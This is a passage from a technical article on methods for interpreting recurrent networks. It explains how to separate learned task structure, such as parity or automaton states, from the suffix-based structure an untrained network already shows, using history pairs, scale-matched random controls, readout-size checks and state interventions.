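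The share on the language is negative because the VLMM did better than the untrained NPM.

The description of the scores also depends on the end point. Measured against the reference value for the language, training removed about four fifths of the untrained NPM's avoidable error. It is equally correct to say that the untrained model achieved two thirds of the improvement.

A small remaining share can also be a large effect. With four symbols, a difference of 0.03 in NNL is 0.06 bits per symbol, or about 120 bits over the 2,000 test symbols of the laser sequence. The trained network therefore gave the whole test sequence a probability roughly 10³⁶ times higher than the untrained NPM did.

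The main problem is that two models can get similar scores in different ways. Training could have completely removed the suffix order and given the network another way to score 0.14. The share would still be 97%, even though the architecture would explain nothing about how the trained network works.

### Equal scores from different states

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) gives an example of networks that produce the same outputs from very different states. It studies recurrent networks that choose an agent's actions. In the trained networks, the geometry of the hidden states closely followed the geometry of the behaviour, with canonical correlations above 0.7 in ten or more dimensions. (Canonical correlation finds the directions in two sets of measurements that vary together most closely.)

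A match between a network's states and the structure of its behaviour could arise just because the state space has 256 to 512 dimensions, or because the states have to produce the right actions. To check, the researchers took an untrained network with random weights and made it output the correct actions. Its states were disordered and did not resemble the structure of the behaviour. The comparison used 10,000 samples from each network.

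Matching the accuracy of a Markov model also doesn't show whether a network tracks beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports that Qwen 3.5 9B predicted four representative hidden Markov sources about as accurately as Markov approximations of order 4 to 11. The paper claims only a match in accuracy, since a rule based on a short suffix could do as well without tracking any beliefs.

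To look for beliefs themselves, the researchers kept the language model fixed and changed its input. They gave it sequences whose tokens were independent, or depended only on the previous token, and tried to decode the full source's beliefs from the activations. The probes still did surprisingly well for three of the four source types, although the input lacked the longer structure. Therefore, only the improvement in decoding when the input comes from the full source is evidence that the model tracks that structure. Across sources, this improvement correlated with the one theory predicts at 0.59 to 0.86, depending on the source type and the model. The same control works for a recurrent network and needs no second network.

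### Histories with the same suffix and different task states

Chosen pairs of histories can separate suffix order from task structure more directly than any score. The test needs a precise definition of "task state". *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) uses the standard notion from automata theory, Nerode equivalence. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is either accepted after both or rejected after both, and equivalent histories lead to the same state of the smallest automaton for the language. Histories that permit the same next symbols aren't necessarily equivalent, as nodes 1 and 3 of Reber's grammar show.

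Parity is a good test case because no suffix of any fixed length determines whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Consider three histories:

- A = 000110 has two 1s, so its parity is even.
- B = 100110 has three 1s, so its parity is odd.
- C = 011011 has four 1s, so its parity is even.

Sequences A and B have the same last five symbols but different parity. A and C have the same parity but end in different symbols. The untrained unit r' = 0.5r + 0.5x, started at 0, gives A the state 0.375, B 0.391 and C 0.844. A's state is therefore close to B's and far from C's, the opposite of what the parity task requires.

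A real test would average over many such pairs. The table gives root-mean-square distances for long random histories, calculated for the untrained unit and for two idealized networks that have solved the task. The first idealized network's state is a single number, 0 for even and 1 for odd. The second network's state also includes a number that holds the latest symbol.

| Pair of histories | Untrained unit | Parity only | Parity and latest symbol |
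|---|---|---|---|
| Same last five symbols, same parity | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |
| Same last five symbols, different parity | 0.013 | 1 | 1 |
| Different latest symbol, same parity | 0.54 | 0 | 1 |
| Different latest symbol, different parity | 0.54 | 1 | 1.41 |

The untrained unit's distances depend only on the suffix. In the network that holds parity alone, the distances depend only on parity. The network that also holds the latest symbol resembles many trained networks with spare units. Its states cluster by latest symbol, so an analyst who looked only at the clusters might attribute them to the architecture. But among pairs with the same suffix, the distance is 0 when the parity matches and 1 when it differs, which shows that the network has also learned parity.

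The shared suffix should be longer than the untrained network's memory. In the untrained unit, the distance between the states for histories of different parity falls from 0.10 with two shared symbols to 0.0004 with ten. In a network that stores parity in stable states, this distance stays the same. It is best to plot the distance at several suffix lengths for both the trained network and its initial version.

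Pairs with different suffixes instead test whether the network has merged histories that the task treats alike. A network can learn to keep old information without merging any histories. It can also learn to keep information and to merge histories at different times, as van Rossem and Saxe (2025) found for parity in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a recurrent network with 100 rectified linear units on all strings of up to ten symbols. After every pass through the data, they extracted an automaton by treating histories with the same hidden vector as one state.

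1. At the start, the small random weights gave an automaton with few states and random outputs.
2. The automaton then grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data.
3. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite. The network then generalized to much longer strings, with tests of up to 10,000 symbols.

An automaton can therefore be small before training because small weights leave the states too close together to distinguish, and small after training because the network has solved the task. Checking which histories share a state distinguishes these cases, but counting states does not. All 103,460 pairs that merged during training agreed on every possible future output. If suffix order had produced the mergers, about half of the pairs would have differed in parity.

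Van Rossem and Saxe's theory also predicts that histories merge only if they are long enough. A network that has solved parity may therefore keep separate states for some short histories, so the merging test should use long ones.

Some tasks have no pairs of histories that share a long suffix but differ in task state. In Reber's grammar, the last two letters determine the node, so only the merging test is possible. In a random five-state automaton, about one pair in ten is still in different states after ten shared symbols, so the analyst has to search for such pairs. Running the automaton alongside the network, as Muškardin and colleagues did to label states, makes the search easy. Natural language has no known automaton, but one can build pairs around a single grammatical rule. For example, "the key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinets" end in the same three words but need different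 verb forms.

A positive result on pairs with the same suffix shows that the network retains information from before the suffix. A random network might also pass if its memory is longer than the suffix.

### When the untrained baseline is too weak

An untrained network may do worse than a trained one only because its activations are too small or it forgets too quickly. Heap and colleagues saw signs of this in transformers. When they redrew a trained model's weights at random, keeping the trained mean and variance, the result resembled the trained model more than its actual initial version did. The difference was clearest in the L1 norm, a measure of total activation, in the larger models. They suspect that training changes the size of the weights a great deal.

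The effect of scale depends on the analysis method. K-means finds the same clusters if every distance grows by the same factor. The results may change with DBSCAN, which uses a fixed radius, and with methods that cut the state space into boxes of fixed size or merge states within a fixed tolerance.

One can easily match the size of the trained weights by shuffling the entries of each matrix, but the shuffled network may have a very different memory. In the earlier example of 256 tanh units with g = 0.9, training adds a rank-one change that gives the recurrent matrix an eigenvalue near 1.5, so the network can retain the sign of a past input. Shuffling spreads this change over the whole matrix, which raises g only from 0.900 to 0.905, so the shuffled network's state still loses information about past inputs.

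A better control matches the forgetting itself:

1. Measure the distance between the trained network's states against the length of the shared suffix.
2. Draw random weights and rescale the recurrent matrix until the untrained network's distances shrink at about the same rate.
3. Rescale the input weights until the states are spread about as widely as the trained ones.
4. Repeat the original analysis on this network, with several random draws.

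Changing the input weights can change the rate of forgetting, so steps 2 and 3 may need repeating. This network deliberately has different weights from the initial one, so it can supplement the comparison with the initial weights but can't replace it.

If the matched network has the same structure as the trained one, training may have only lengthened the memory. That is still learning, since the task may need a longer memory, but it's much less than learning a grammar. If no contracting random network can match the trained one because some differences never fade, then a network that started as a contraction must have gone through a bifurcation during training.

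### When the untrained baseline is too strong

A powerful readout can make an untrained network look as if it had solved the task. Tiňo and colleagues argue that a random network with small weights can reproduce any definite memory machine if its readout is flexible enough. By their argument, 1,024 random units and a linear readout are enough to compute parity on all strings of exactly ten symbols. The readout would in effect store the answer for each of the 1,024 strings.

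In a string of 20 symbols, the last ten alone carry no information about the parity of the whole string. If the older symbols have faded below the noise, a readout from an untrained network is right about half the time, while a network that has learned the automaton remains accurate. Tests of any memory claim should therefore include sequences much longer than those used to fit the readout.

For tasks without such a clean test, one can vary the size of the readout and the amount of data used to fit it. If the untrained network does well only with hundreds of regions or, like Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, with a large labelled sample, training has made the information easier to use even though it was already there. Comparing the networks only at the largest readout would hide this.

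The readout should also suit the claim. An Elman network has one layer of output weights, so a linear readout is the right choice for claims about what the network itself can use. A more flexible readout tests whether the states contain the information in any form, and the states of untrained networks often do.

### Changing the state to see whether the network uses it

A pattern in the states can come from training and still have no effect on the network's output. One can test for an effect by changing the state while the network is running and observing the outputs that follow. Replacing the whole state with one from a different input history is uninformative. Past inputs affect a recurrent network's later outputs only through the state, so the network must continue as if it had received the other history. The intervention has to change only the part of the state thought to carry the structure.

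Pairs with the same suffix can be used to find that part. In the parity example, subtracting the state after A from the state after B gives a vector that contains the difference in parity and very little about recent symbols. One can add this vector to the state after C and let the network read 0, 1, 0. The correct answers for these symbols after C are even, odd, odd, but if the network uses this direction to track parity, adding the vector should change its answers to odd, even, even.

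The test needs two comparisons. Adding a random vector of the same length should not reverse the answers. If it does, the reversal is not specific to the vector being tested. Adding the corresponding vector to the untrained network, with a fitted readout, should have an effect that fades as the network reads more symbols. In the untrained unit, the difference between A and B is only 0.016 and halves at every step. If the vector fails to reverse the trained network's answers, the result is harder to interpret, because the network might store parity along different directions depending on the recent symbols.

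*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* uses similar interventions on transformers. The researchers shifted the activations at the last few positions towards a different belief, and the model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, each belief also determines the next-token probabilities, so the change might have acted through those alone. It is unresolved whether the additional information in the beliefs affects later predictions. In a recurrent network, the analyst can check this by letting the network read several more symbols after the change, as in the parity example.

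Interventions can produce false positives if the method for finding the relevant part of the activations is too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained maps that match parts of a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They then swapped those parts between inputs and measured how often the network's output matched the algorithm's. With their most complex nonlinear map, a randomly initialised network agreed with the algorithm in over 80% of cases on a task with two possible answers. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, randomly initialised language models reached 100% agreement.

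They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for it. One assumption is that different inputs lead to different activations, which random recurrent networks satisfy almost surely if precision is unlimited. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. On the name task, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model. A test of a recurrent network should therefore use a simple map, chosen in advance, and repeat the same fitting procedure on the untrained network.

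Even a clean positive result from an intervention shows only that the network uses a structure, not that it learned the structure. An untrained NPM also uses its suffix clusters, in the sense that moving its state to another region changes its prediction. Concluding that a network learned a structure and uses it requires both the intervention and a control that lacks the structure.

### Findings, controls and conclusions

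| Finding in the trained network | Suitable control | If the control gives the same result | If the trained network clearly differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its states form clusters | Same network at its initial weights, same clustering, several seeds | The architecture and the input are enough to explain the clusters | Training changed the clusters, though perhaps only their scale |
| Its clusters predict the next symbol well | VLMM with as many contexts, and the best VLMM of any size | Recent symbols are enough to explain the prediction | The clusters summarise the past better, which may be true before training too |
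| It performs the task well | Random recurrent weights with a trained readout | This score doesn't require trained recurrence, but the states may still differ | Training the input or recurrent weights helped, given this readout |
| Its clusters match the states of an automaton | Pairs with the same long suffix and different task states, before and after training | Suffix order may explain the match | If only the trained network separates the pairs, it learned to keep older information that the task needs |
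| It groups histories that the task treats alike | Pairs with different suffixes and the same task state, before and after training | Training did not merge these histories | If only the trained network brings them together and keeps other task states apart, it learned the grouping |
| Its states have more structure than before training | Random network with the same scale and rate of forgetting | Training may only have changed the scale or the length of the memory | The arrangement of the weights matters, beyond their size and the rate of forgetting |
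| Changing part of the state changes its output | Random change of the same size, and the same procedure on the untrained network | The effect isn't specific to the structure, or doesn't depend on training | The trained network uses this part of the state |
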